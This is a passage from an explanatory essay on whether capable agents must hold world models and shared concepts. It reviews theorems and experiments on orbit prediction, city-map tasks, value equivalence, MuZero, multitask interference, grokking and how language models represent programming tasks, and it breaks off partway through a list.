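The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, and a second theorem shows that the exception is real. If the robot only has to open the jar with its next action, it just needs to know that twisting works better than tapping. It will twist whether twisting works 30% or 90% of the time, so its choice doesn't reveal the success rate. If it has to bet on how many of a long series of attempts will succeed, the right choice does depend on that rate.

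### Chance, hidden facts and changed surroundings

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. For agents that act at random, *δ* must be below 1/2. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible robot, even though it knows nothing about the jars. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

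*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxed the theorem in another way, by requiring the agent to do well only on average. The proof depends on how much a wrong bet lowers the agent's chance of winning. Suppose one bet has a 70% chance of winning and the other 30%. An agent that picks the worse one a fifth of the time wins 62% of the time instead of 70%, a shortfall of about 11%. When the chances are nearly even, picking the worse bet makes almost no difference. An agent with a small average shortfall therefore can't often be wrong when one bet is clearly better. However, the guarantee no longer becomes exact as goals get longer. If the average shortfall is 5%, the upper bound on the average error stays above 0.05 no matter how long the goals are.

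It is harder to say what an agent must know when it can't observe everything. Nayebi points out that different hidden mechanisms can then produce the same observations, so good performance may not reveal which mechanism produced them. But the agent's memory must differ between histories that make clearly different outcomes likely.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that works in several domains and has to find out for itself which one it is in. Suppose a robot works in two homes with jars that look the same, but the lids turn left in one home and right in the other. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the robot does nearly as well as possible in both homes, its memory when it faces a closed jar must differ between them. Suppose the robot loses ten points for turning the lid the wrong way and falls at most one point short of the best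 possible score in each home. If it always reaches the jar and delay doesn't matter, its ranges of memory states in the two homes can overlap by at most 20%.

A general agent therefore can't be entirely context-free. It could still have a context-free concept of a jar, with a separate record of which home the agent is in. Its memory as a whole would then differ between homes while the part about jars stayed the same. Yamin and colleagues also prove that one can decode the probabilities of what happens next from an agent's memory, but only if the memory contains enough to predict how well each action would do on a set of one-step test goals.

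Surroundings can also change after the agent has finished learning. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that still makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which includes what causes what. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. Suppose the doctor can diagnose infections on an ordinary ward by knowing only that infection and fever usually go together. If everyone on the new ward has taken a drug that lowers fever, the doctor needs to know that infection causes fever to work out that a normal temperature no longer makes infection unlikely.

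Their proof also uses the points where the best decision switches, this time as the researcher mixes different changes in different proportions. A perfect agent's switching points determine the causal model in almost all cases. For an imperfect agent, the error in the model grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall, as long as the shortfall is small. The theorem has two main limits. The agent must cope with changes to every part of the environment, although it may know what has changed. Its decisions also must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers diagnosis but not treatment. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove the second limit.

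### A lookup table would pass

None of these theorems requires the agent to store its knowledge in a particular form. Richens and colleagues' proof uses only which action the agent chooses, given its goal and its history. If we replace the robot with the immense table of right actions described earlier, and the table's entries meet the bound, we can use the same bets to extract the same world model from it. Richens and colleagues call an agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a world model, and they say they have not shown that the agent uses the model for anything, such as planning. Similarly, a list of the quickest route between every two stations contains enough information to draw a map of the railway, even if nobody has drawn one.

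Storing the agent's choices in a table would waste memory. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20, or 2,000, transition probabilities. If an agent faces 100 different bets about each of them, a table of just its first choices needs 200,000 entries. An agent with limited memory would do better to store the 2,000 probabilities and work out its choices from them.

But even that agent wouldn't need a concept of a jar. The model that Richens and colleagues recover is a list of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. A kitchen with a full jar and a kitchen with an empty one are two different states, and nothing in the list shows that both contain a jar. An agent could use one set of probabilities for jars and an unrelated set for folders and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore guarantees only that someone who asks the agent enough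 questions can work out the probabilities. It doesn't guarantee even the recoverable grade, which requires a readout that can find a concept in an individual representation.

Nayebi also finds that tests that fall into separate blocks favour information organized in modules. A second result is that if two agents make almost no errors and draw no more distinctions than they need, they must sort situations into the same groups, but only "up to invertible recoding", so each can represent the groups in its own way. Braun and colleagues' linear networks could likewise rearrange their activations without changing their output.

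The claim that a coherent model represents each thing only once is also logically too strong. The robot could keep three records of where the olives are, with a routine that updates all three whenever one changes, and behave just as coherently as a robot with a single record. But the routine would need a way to find the entry about the olives in each record and to translate a change from one record to another, which is roughly what the mappable grade requires. Coherence therefore requires separate records to be linked in this way, but it doesn't require identical representations.

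### Predicting orbits without gravity

Experiments can show whether a network that predicts well has learned something other tasks can use. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases such a test on the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on two bodies' masses and the distance between them. Force is a much more reusable concept than the ellipse, because the same force also explains tides and falling apples, while an ellipse describes only the path of one body around another.

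Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and turned the positions of the planets into sequences of tokens, 20 billion in all. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It did this almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² measures how much of the variation the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.)

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. A simple method did well with the same number of examples when it was given the planets' masses, positions and velocities directly.

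In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five random samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. They conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so the results may only show that no simple formula describes its predictions. The comparison with the simple method was also uneven, because only the simple method received the masses. The network couldn't work out the strength of the force from positions alone, since a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, although it did receive two true values from each test system. This doesn't explain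 the poor results for our own solar system, because there Vafa and colleagues had scaled the forces so that mass made no difference.

Researchers found something similar in networks that were trained on the board game Othello and almost always chose legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. It seemed to have kept only as much information about the board as its original task required.

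However, training on Othello moves did help with other tasks. A transformer with this training learned to tell with 95.6% accuracy which player had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. Yet the trained network did no better on Vafa and colleagues' measures of whether a network generalizes according to the state of the board, and it did worse on one. A network can evidently learn something useful for new tasks without doing well on these measures.

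They also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of them, but was not told that these 10 values were forces. Most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

The orbit results are consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem. The theorem's definition of a world model requires only accurate predictions of the next state, and the orbit network makes those, although it has no actions to choose. But the network seems to lack a representation of force that a new task could use.

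### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had fed positions into the network. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, which was random at the start of training. The lists for neighbouring positions therefore began no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these lists with an *R*² of only about 0.86. A network can't calculate distances accurately from such imprecise coordinates, and gravity depends on distance.

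They trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding a little noise so that the networks would learn to correct their own errors. These networks predicted better than networks that used bins. What they represented depended on how many past positions they received. A network that received the last 100 positions represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). A network that received only the last two represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two positions are enough to work out how a planet is moving and where the force will take it next, but not to fit an ellipse accurately.

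The networks that represented ellipses made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors. A network trained only to predict orbits as well as possible would therefore learn to represent ellipses, which are less reusable than forces. Liu and colleagues suggest that only a network that represents forces could handle situations very unlike its training data, but they call this speculation. They also simplified the original problem, and they used only linear probes, so they didn't test whether a network could use forces in a new task.

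All these orbit networks learned just one task before the researchers tested them. A general agent learns many tasks, which might push it towards representations that those tasks can share.

### Seven tasks about the same cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this with a world simple enough to control completely. It consists of the 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 people, placed on a flat map. A small transformer receives only an arbitrary number for each city, never its location. It has to answer questions of up to seven kinds:

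- the distance between two cities
- the area of the triangle formed by three cities
- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- whether a city lies inside the shape formed by several others
- the perimeter of a shape
- whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others

Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. The distance task produced long threads, the angle task a fairly smooth sheet, and the compass task separate clusters. Park could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of these networks with a linear probe.

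Park compared the arrangements using centred kernel alignment, or CKA. To calculate it, first subtract the average representation from the representation of each city. Then take every pair of cities, multiply their two lists number by number, and add up the results. This gives a table **K** of how similar the cities are to one another in the first network. Make a table **L** in the same way for the second network, then compare the two tables:

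CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²)

The result is between 0 and 1. Rotating one network's arrangement or changing its overall size makes no difference. Suppose there are only three cities and each network represents a city with one number:

| Network | Paris | Berlin | Warsaw | CKA with network A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| C | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
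| D | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Network B has the same arrangement as A on a larger scale. Network C doesn't distinguish Berlin from Warsaw, but its score is still 0.75. A high CKA therefore means that two networks arrange the cities in broadly similar ways, though they may still differ on individual cities. A CKA of 1 means that a rotation, a shift and a change of scale turn one arrangement into the other. This resembles the mappable grade, except that it compares two networks instead of two contexts in one network.

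For networks trained on one task, CKA was as low as 0.48 for some pairs of tasks, even excluding the crossing task, which no network could learn on its own. Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike. For example, a network trained on distances and areas resembled one trained on perimeters and on which cities lie inside a shape. Across networks with no shared task, average CKA in the later layers rose to about 0.85 with two tasks each and stayed there with three.

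Park takes this as partial support for the idea that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so that networks trained on many tasks have to become more alike. The networks trained on one task were also accurate, so better performance alone doesn't explain why the others became alike. Every network was trained on the same total number of examples, counting repeats, but each task had its own million examples. Networks with more tasks therefore had more distinct examples and repeated them less often, which might account for some of the effect.

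The crossing task is the clearest sign that sharing can be necessary in practice. Networks trained on it alone did little better than guessing, and Park couldn't recover the cities' coordinates from them. When Park paired it with any one of the other tasks, networks learned it. Park suggests that the other task gives the network a map it can use to work out whether lines cross. Training on several tasks may instead help networks get past points where learning stalls, regardless of what the tasks have in common. Under either explanation, the result only concerns what these networks could learn with a given amount of training, so it doesn't show that a network must have other tasks to represent crossing lines.

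A network trained on all seven tasks learned them all. When Park plotted its representations along the directions in which they varied most, they formed a recognizable map of the world.

### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

If the seven-task network has one map that serves every task, it should be able to use a new city in all seven tasks after learning it through one. To check this, Park invented 100 cities, placed them in the Atlantic and called them Atlantis. Park then fine-tuned the network on 100,000 questions of one kind, each involving at least one new city. Park also included some of the original questions about the old cities to keep the network from forgetting what it had learned, then tested it on all seven kinds of question about Atlantis.

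The result depended on which task introduced the cities. The network got substantially better at every kind of question about them after learning about them through angles. After learning about them through distances, it could answer distance questions but did no better on the other tasks.

The distance questions contained enough information to work out where Atlantis was. Each new city appeared in about a thousand of them on average, and on a flat map the distances from a place to three known cities are enough to locate it, unless the three lie in a line. But the training didn't make that information available for the other tasks.

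Park next fine-tuned the network on two tasks at once, using each of the 21 possible pairs. After training on pairs that included distance, the network often did worse on a test than it had after the better of the two tasks alone, although one would expect it to do at least as well. Adding true information about the distances to the new cities made the network worse at using those cities in other tasks.

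To see where the network had put the new cities, Park fitted a linear probe to 4,000 of the old ones and applied it to Atlantis. When the network had been trained on angles and compass directions, the probe placed the new cities fairly accurately. When the training had included distances, the probe's errors were almost ten times as large. A network that had Atlantis in its original training data placed it as accurately as any other city, so its location in the middle of the ocean was not the problem. A network with about four times as many parameters had the same trouble, so small size was not an obvious cause either.

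The tasks whose training carried over to other tasks tended to be those that had produced similar representations when Park trained a separate network on each. This is only a noisy correlation. Park's explanation is that a network can use a shared map to answer questions but fail to update that map when it learns. Training adjusts whichever weights reduce errors on the current task, and the other tasks may hardly use the weights adjusted for the distance task.

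This weakens the argument from coherence, which assumes that if an agent's tasks share a representation of each thing, a change learned in one task will hold in all of them. Park's network had such a representation of the old cities, as far as probes and plots could show, but what it learned about new cities in one task sometimes didn't carry over to other tasks. Shared concepts therefore don't guarantee coherent updates, though they may make them possible, as they seem to have done with angles.

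These networks were small, and the experiment didn't test whether a network can revise what it already knows, because Park added new cities instead of moving old ones. Language models can also use a new fact without further training if someone includes it in the prompt. Park notes that this tends to work better than fine-tuning. A robot built on such a model could read a note about the olives before every task and would then look for them in the fridge.

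## The case for representations made for one task

A robot that reads a note about the olives before every task has one record that all its tasks share, and it may need few other shared records. An agent is general if it succeeds at many tasks, and for any one task somebody can build or train a representation that suits it. An agent with a suitable representation for each task, and a way of choosing among them, would therefore be general without any context-free concepts.

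This argument is sound for a fixed list of tasks. In the extreme case, an agent could look up every right action in an immense table, so shared concepts are not logically necessary. It is less clear whether a collection of representations, each made for one task, could work for an agent with limited data and memory.

### A separate representation for every job

Suppose someone has trained a robot separately for each of 1,000 household jobs, and the family now asks it to do a new one, watering the plants. The robot could learn the job from scratch, but that may take far more examples than it will get. It could instead use what it learned for a similar job, such as filling the kettle, but then it is reusing a representation. A defender of task-specific representations could reply that an agent trained for enough jobs will always have one that is close to the new one. That is plausible within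 a kitchen, but a defender who says this accepts that similar tasks share representations, and the reply is weaker when the new task is in another domain.

Choosing a representation takes little computation if every request comes with a label, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of 1,024. But a request like "put the biscuits where the children can't reach them" has no label, so the robot has to work out what kind of job it is. The part of the system that chooses therefore needs a representation that covers all the jobs, though this can be coarse because it is used only to tell the jobs apart, not to do them. Errors in choosing also add up. If a job has ten steps that each need a different representation, and the robot picks the right one 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

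Updating is the most serious problem. If *K* tasks each have their own record of where the olives are, the robot has to correct *K* records when the family moves them. With 100 records and a 99% chance of correcting each one, all of them are right only about 37% of the time. A routine could copy the change to every record, but then the records would have to be linked, as the argument from coherence requires. One advantage of separate records is that a false report about the olives misleads the robot in only one task.

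### Robots without a map

Rodney Brooks's robots avoided the updating problem by storing very little. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from a continual loop of sensing and acting. His robots had layers of simple behaviours that connected sensors to motors, with no central model. In an early robot called Allen, one layer steered away from obstacles, a second made the robot wander, and a third made it head for distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one. A later robot, Herbert, looked for empty drinks cans in offices and picked them up.

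If someone moves a chair, a robot like this has no record to correct and will sense the chair in its new place. But that only works for things the robot can sense. It can't see olives behind a fridge door, so it has to remember where they are or search the kitchen every time.

Richens and colleagues write that later agents have largely borne out Brooks's view, because some handle a wide range of tasks without being given an explicit model. They add that evidence is growing that such agents learn implicit models, and that some may even plan. This fits their theorem that agents able to reach many long goals must contain a world model. Many of these agents are single networks trained on many tasks, not collections of separate behaviours. Their success shows that engineers don't need to build in a model by hand, but it doesn't show that each task can have its own representation.

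### Intelligence as relative to tasks

If a robot can leave part of its work to its surroundings, it may be wrong to credit the robot alone with the result. Barack and Jaegle apply this view to both tools and surroundings. In a variant of their Manhattan example, a man with Alzheimer's disease uses a notebook to find his way. Without it, he does no better than the man who has only the street grid to help him, so they count the notebook as part of the system that navigates.

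Barack and Jaegle also compare Fred, a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, with George, who pushes buttons in a factory in the year 3000. George makes better tools with less effort, but only because of the factory, and each would do badly on a test designed for the other. They add that agents with limited memory and processing power adapt to their own surroundings, and conclude that the idea of a truly general artificial intelligence is incoherent unless someone qualifies "general". Even a test made up of many tasks measures only how well an agent does on that test. If one agent scores 1.0 on one task and 0 on another, and a second agent scores 0.5 on both, they are equal only if we choose to weight the tasks equally.

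If this is right, an agent can only be a set of abilities suited to particular tasks and settings. But Barack and Jaegle allow comparisons over a stated set of tasks in a stated setting, and the argument for shared concepts requires only such comparisons. We can still ask whether an agent with limited data could succeed at a wide set of tasks, including some that nobody prepared it for, without reusing what it knows. The notebook is also a poor example of separate representations, because a man who writes down an address once can use it for many journeys.

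### Olives, cherries and value equivalence

There is also a mathematical argument for leaving out whatever a task doesn't need. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from how an agent uses a model to plan. To find the value of each state under a policy, meaning the total reward it can expect from there, the agent starts with a guess *v* and repeatedly improves it:

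new *v*(state) = expected [reward + *γ* × *v*(next state)]

As before, *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same result with either model for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets, even if the models differ in every other way.

For example, suppose a robot reaches into a dark cupboard that contains jars of olives and jars of cherries. It has a 0.7 probability of taking out olives and a 0.3 probability of taking out cherries. If its task is to clear the cupboard, either jar is worth 1 point. If its task is to serve olives, olives are worth 1 and cherries are worth nothing. We can ignore delay and compare three models of what happens when the robot reaches in:

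| Model | Olives | Cherries | Value when clearing | Value when serving olives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Inaccurate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Merged into "a jar" | – | – | 1 | unknown |

The three models are value equivalent for clearing the cupboard, and the merged one is the simplest. Serving olives requires the accurate model. If the robot could instead open a tin of olives worth 0.5, the inaccurate model would lead it to choose the tin, although the cupboard has the higher expected value.

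Grimm and colleagues also prove that a model that is right for some value functions is right for every weighted sum of them. If olives are worth *x* and cherries *y*, the value of reaching in is *y* times its value for clearing plus (*x* − *y*) times its value for serving olives. For serving cherries, *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the value is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. A robot with one model that works for both clearing and serving olives therefore doesn't have to learn anything more about the cupboard to serve cherries. A robot with a separate model for each task may have to learn more, because its clearing model may have merged the two jars.

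The more a model has to do, the less freedom it has to be wrong. In an environment with *S* states and *A* actions, a model that has to be right for *m* policies and *k* value functions leaves at most

*S* × (*SA* − *mk*)

numbers undetermined, provided that the rewards are known and none of the policies or functions is a combination of the others. With 20 states, 5 actions and 5 policies, this is 1,900 for one value function, 1,000 for ten and zero for twenty. At zero, only the accurate model is left.

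Value equivalence therefore supports both sides. In Grimm and colleagues' experiments with simple games and navigation problems, agents with models of limited size did better when the models were trained to get values right than when they were trained to predict the next state. The difference was especially clear with small models. Limited memory was one of the main reasons for an agent to share concepts, but here it is a reason to ignore differences that don't matter to the current task. An agent that uses one model for many tasks, however, can ignore fewer of those differences.

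MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model of this kind. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the model is trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, but never directly to predict the next state. The survey notes that such a model can be enough for a limited set of policies even if it describes the environment incorrectly.

That restriction has drawbacks. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model has trouble evaluating policies not seen in training, which limits how much planning can improve its play. MuZero partly makes up for this by steering its search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

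MuZero can also fail to update its value estimates across an environment when the reward changes in one part of it. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes why. MuZero stores a target value with each past experience and trains on these targets again later. The targets for the rest of the environment stay the same, although the change should affect them too. In Atari games, MuZero's search looks only five steps ahead, so it can't discover a more distant change by planning. The robot that keeps looking for olives in the cupboard has the same problem, but MuZero has it within a single task.

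### A whale and a boat

Sharing a representation between tasks can also make it harder for an agent to do them at the same time. In 1975 the psychologist L. H. Shaffer reported that people can learn fairly easily to type from a printed page while repeating what they hear. Reading aloud while taking dictation is much harder. One explanation is that the first pair of tasks uses separate representations, while both tasks in the second pair need the same representations of sounds and letters.

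In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) studied this in networks that control a simulated drone over an ocean. The drone receives satellite coordinates and a camera image, and it can report a position in the image or name an object. The two inputs and two outputs make four tasks. Suppose the drone has to find the given coordinates in the image and, at the same time, name the object the camera shows.

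If the tasks share representations as much as possible, one set of hidden units represents the coordinates, another represents the image, and both sets connect to both outputs. The coordinates connect to the object output because another of the four tasks is to say what the drone expects to find at a location. When the network does the two chosen tasks together, it also does the other two. If there is usually a whale at those coordinates but the camera shows a boat, the object output receives both answers. A network with a separate set of hidden units for each task avoids this conflict, but each set has to learn from its own task's examples.

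The difference between fully shared and fully separate networks grows with the number of tasks. Ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output make 100 tasks. A fully shared network needs ten sets of hidden units for these but can do only one task at a time. Giving each task its own set takes 100 sets, but lets the network do up to ten tasks at once, as long as no two use the same input or output.

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and others used simulations and mathematics to show that small networks learn faster when their tasks share representations, but can then do fewer tasks at once. Ravi and colleagues later reported the same trade-off in deeper networks. Networks tend to form shared representations when they practise one task at a time, but form separate ones when they practise several at once.

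Whether a shared or a separate network is better depends on the penalty for doing tasks one after another. Ravi and colleagues divide the reward for each task by 1 + *c* if the drone takes the tasks in turn, where *c* is the size of the penalty. Suppose that, early in training, a shared network is right 90% of the time and a separate one 60% of the time. If *c* is 1, the shared network, which has to take the tasks in turn, gets an average reward of 0.45 per task, while the separate one, which can do them at once, gets 0.6. If *c* is 0.2, the shared network's average rises to 0.75. Ravi and colleagues also built an agent that isn't given *c* in advance and learns from its rewards which kind of training to use.

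Sharing still has the learning advantages described earlier, and *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) reports that networks tend to form shared representations anyway when tasks have a common structure.

The limit is also easier to get around in an artificial agent than in a brain, because someone can run two copies of the same network, one for the coordinates and one for the camera. The copies share the same weights, and so the same stored concepts, but their activations can't interfere. This takes more computing power but no more training data. Interference is therefore a good reason to keep activations apart when tasks run together, but a much weaker reason to learn a separate concept for each task.

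### Experts inside one network

Many large language models already use a compromise between shared and separate representations. In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each piece of the input to only a few of them. A system with separate representations needs a way to choose among them, which the router provides. The experts usually sit between layers that process every input, so they all receive activations computed by shared layers.

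Kumar and colleagues think that dividing a model into experts could help or hurt. It might keep unrelated abilities from interfering with one another. But if different tasks activate different experts, several experts might each have to learn the same principle, such as how to add. Or each expert might be so large that the division makes little difference. The model learns during training which expert to use for each input, so a researcher can't assume that one expert handles kitchens and another handles computers.

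### Adding 36 and 59

Some researchers have found many narrow rules inside successful networks where they might have expected one general procedure. According to Kumar and colleagues, a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues found that language models doing arithmetic often relied on a collection of rules of thumb, some of which applied only to numbers in a certain range.

A year later, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, roughly by adding a number near 40 to a number near 50 to get a number near 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. Other researchers found similarly narrow rules in a network trained on Othello. One rule was that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. A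 person would learn one rule for capturing discs and apply it anywhere on the board.

The success of these networks supports the idea that many narrow rules can be enough. But a rule can be narrow because it covers few cases or because it applies only in one context. The rule about 6 and 9 covers very few pairs of digits, though a model could use it for bricks, apples and dates. The Othello rule is tied to particular squares. Only the second kind of narrowness counts against context-free concepts, and finding many rules doesn't by itself show which kind they are.

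GPT-3, a language model from 2020, seemed to have separate ways of adding for different objects. Asked how many things someone has who owns 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. Asked the same about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 in all three. GPT-4 got such sums right whatever the objects were. Kumar and colleagues point out that more training may have unified the separate ways of adding, or it may have added enough rules to cover the gaps.

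Small networks can make the first kind of change. Some memorize their training examples and only much later learn to solve new ones, which researchers call grokking. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to zero at 97. Since 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1, dividing 1 by 2 gives 49. There are 9,312 such problems, and a small transformer trained on half of them. It got at least 99% of those right within 1,000 steps, but almost none of the others for tens of thousands of steps. After about 79,000 steps, it could solve the other half too. Over that time, the patterns in its activations gradually became regular. Memorizing answers can therefore be a stage that a network passes through, at least in a domain this small.

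### Winking skulls and symmetrical butterflies

Never getting past that stage might not matter if a model's answers are right, but Kumar and colleagues argue that it affects what the model can learn next. Their main evidence is the pair of skull-drawing networks described earlier. The orderly one came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked.

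Kumar and colleagues tested how easily each network could change by altering one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the Picbreeder network, some weights changed one feature of the skull, such as how far the mouth opened, and one made the skull wink. In the conventionally trained network, every weight they tried distorted the skull in ways that made no sense. The Picbreeder network also represented the skull's approximate left-right symmetry early in its processing, while the other network showed no sign of it in any of its 12 layers before the output.

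The second network could in principle have been just as orderly when looked at in the right way, because the same information can be arranged differently across the units of a layer, as Braun and colleagues showed with linear networks. Kumar and colleagues therefore also looked at combinations of units and changed weights in random directions. In these tests too, only the Picbreeder skull varied in sensible ways.

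Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning explains the difference. Symmetry appeared in the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull long before anything like a skull did, so later changes could build on it. The other network had to learn the whole picture at once. They see a parallel with language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model needs arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly, so it may develop a separate, cruder form of arithmetic just for calculus.

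Sheppard and colleagues found that conventional training can produce more orderly networks when they add a second network that learns to compress the main network's activations into a few numbers and then rebuild them. The main network has to do its task while keeping its activations easy to rebuild. The second network trains only on the activations it already rebuilds best, so that it doesn't simply adapt to the disorderly ones. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had more symmetrical internal patterns, though the results varied between runs and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

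The helper also made learning faster. With a standard penalty on large weights, the transformer typically needed 98,000 steps to solve the unseen division problems. Adding the helper cut this to between 8,000 and 48,000, depending on which part of the transformer it worked on. Each step took more computing, so total computing fell by a smaller proportion than the number of steps.

Orderly representations may not have caused the improvement. In some versions, a helper whose weights stayed random also cut the time, to between 33,000 and 41,000 steps. Merely forcing the transformer to vary its activations in a few ways may therefore account for part of the gain. The experiment also measured how fast a network learned one task, whereas Kumar and colleagues' claim is about learning something new afterwards. Changing a weight by hand doesn't test that claim either. Sheppard and colleagues expect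 benefits for learning tasks in sequence, but leave this for future work.

### From one picture to a language model

Large models may not be like the skull network, which learned a single picture and saw every pixel of it in training. Because it never had to handle an unseen input, it gained little from learning that the two sides match. A language model constantly has to process new sentences, so a rule that covers many of them is much more useful to it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a great many skulls might come to represent their symmetry, though it might only accumulate more fragments.

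Evidence from language models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite several studies that found regular patterns in how these models represent counting, colours and the days of the week. They also cite a 2026 finding that GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes that didn't affect a prompt's meaning. Fractured representations could explain the drop, but a model with unified concepts could also misread an unusual prompt.

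Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a single model may have orderly representations for topics that its training data cover well and fractured ones for the rest. This fits the finding that networks take far longer to grok when they have fewer examples. If they are right, a test on familiar topics would be weak evidence of how the model represents unfamiliar ones.

Kumar and colleagues expected the damage to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where little data exists, and thought models would be clumsy with new material. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against that as a general prediction about performance. They don't show that the models' representations are unified, because mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how a model represents the ideas in it.

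## What language models reuse from one task to another

Researchers can test how a language model represents ideas by altering its activations and seeing how its answers change. Programming suits these tests because people can write the same function in many languages, and a computer can check whether each version works. A model that writes Python, Rust and Haskell might have one representation of adding up a number's digits, or a separate one for each language.

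*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's activations change from one function to another in some languages, then made the same change to the activations while the model was working in a language left out of the measurements.

### Hiding the instructions

A transformer writes one token at a time, using a mechanism called attention to draw on activations from earlier positions in the text. While writing a program, a model can therefore keep using activations from the task description. Christensen and colleagues first had to find out whether the model also stores the task somewhere else.

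Each prompt began with a task description, such as a request for a Rust function that returns the sum of a number's digits, and ended with formatting instructions. After the model had processed the whole prompt, the researchers blocked its attention to the description, so it had to write the program from the activations at the formatting instructions. Those instructions were the same in every prompt, so any information about the task in those activations must have come from the description.

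The experiment used 26 models and 310 tasks (31 functions in each of ten languages). Three of the functions were invented, so models could not solve every task from memory alone. A program counted as correct only if it passed six tests. The strongest coders still wrote a substantial share of correct programs after the description was gone, while weaker models lost more of their ability. Many of the strongest models have layers that can attend only to nearby text or that keep a running memory, which may push them to carry information forward.

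The shared ending doesn't hold everything. When Christensen and colleagues gave one model up to ten extra instructions, such as which variable names to use, it needed a longer ending to store them all. It tended to lose the instructions least related to the computation, although it followed all of them when it could see the description. For a complicated program, a model probably combines what it has stored with rereading the description.

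### A change measured in other languages

Christensen and colleagues' hypothesis is that the activations at the shared ending are roughly a sum:

state ≈ base + function + language + strategy

The base is the same for every task. The strategy is either iteration, in which a program repeats a step in a loop, or recursion, in which it calls itself. If the hypothesis is right, changing the function changes the state by the same amount in every language.

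Suppose a state consists of two numbers. In Ruby, the state is (4, 1) for adding up digits and (6, 2) for multiplying them. In Java, the two states are (9, 3) and (11, 4). The difference is (2, 1) in both languages. If the state for adding up digits in Rust is (5, 7), then adding (2, 1) should give (7, 8), and the model should write a Rust program that multiplies digits, even if nobody has measured the state for multiplication in Rust.

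This is the additive grade, with the function as the concept and the programming language as the context. A merely mappable representation would generally fail the test, because if each language rotated the states differently, the change from addition to multiplication would point in a different direction in each language, and the average over the other languages would be of little use in Rust.

The researchers used such changes, which they call edits, in three tests:

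- Transport replaces one function with another. The prompt asks for a digit sum in Rust, and the edited model should write a digit product in Rust.
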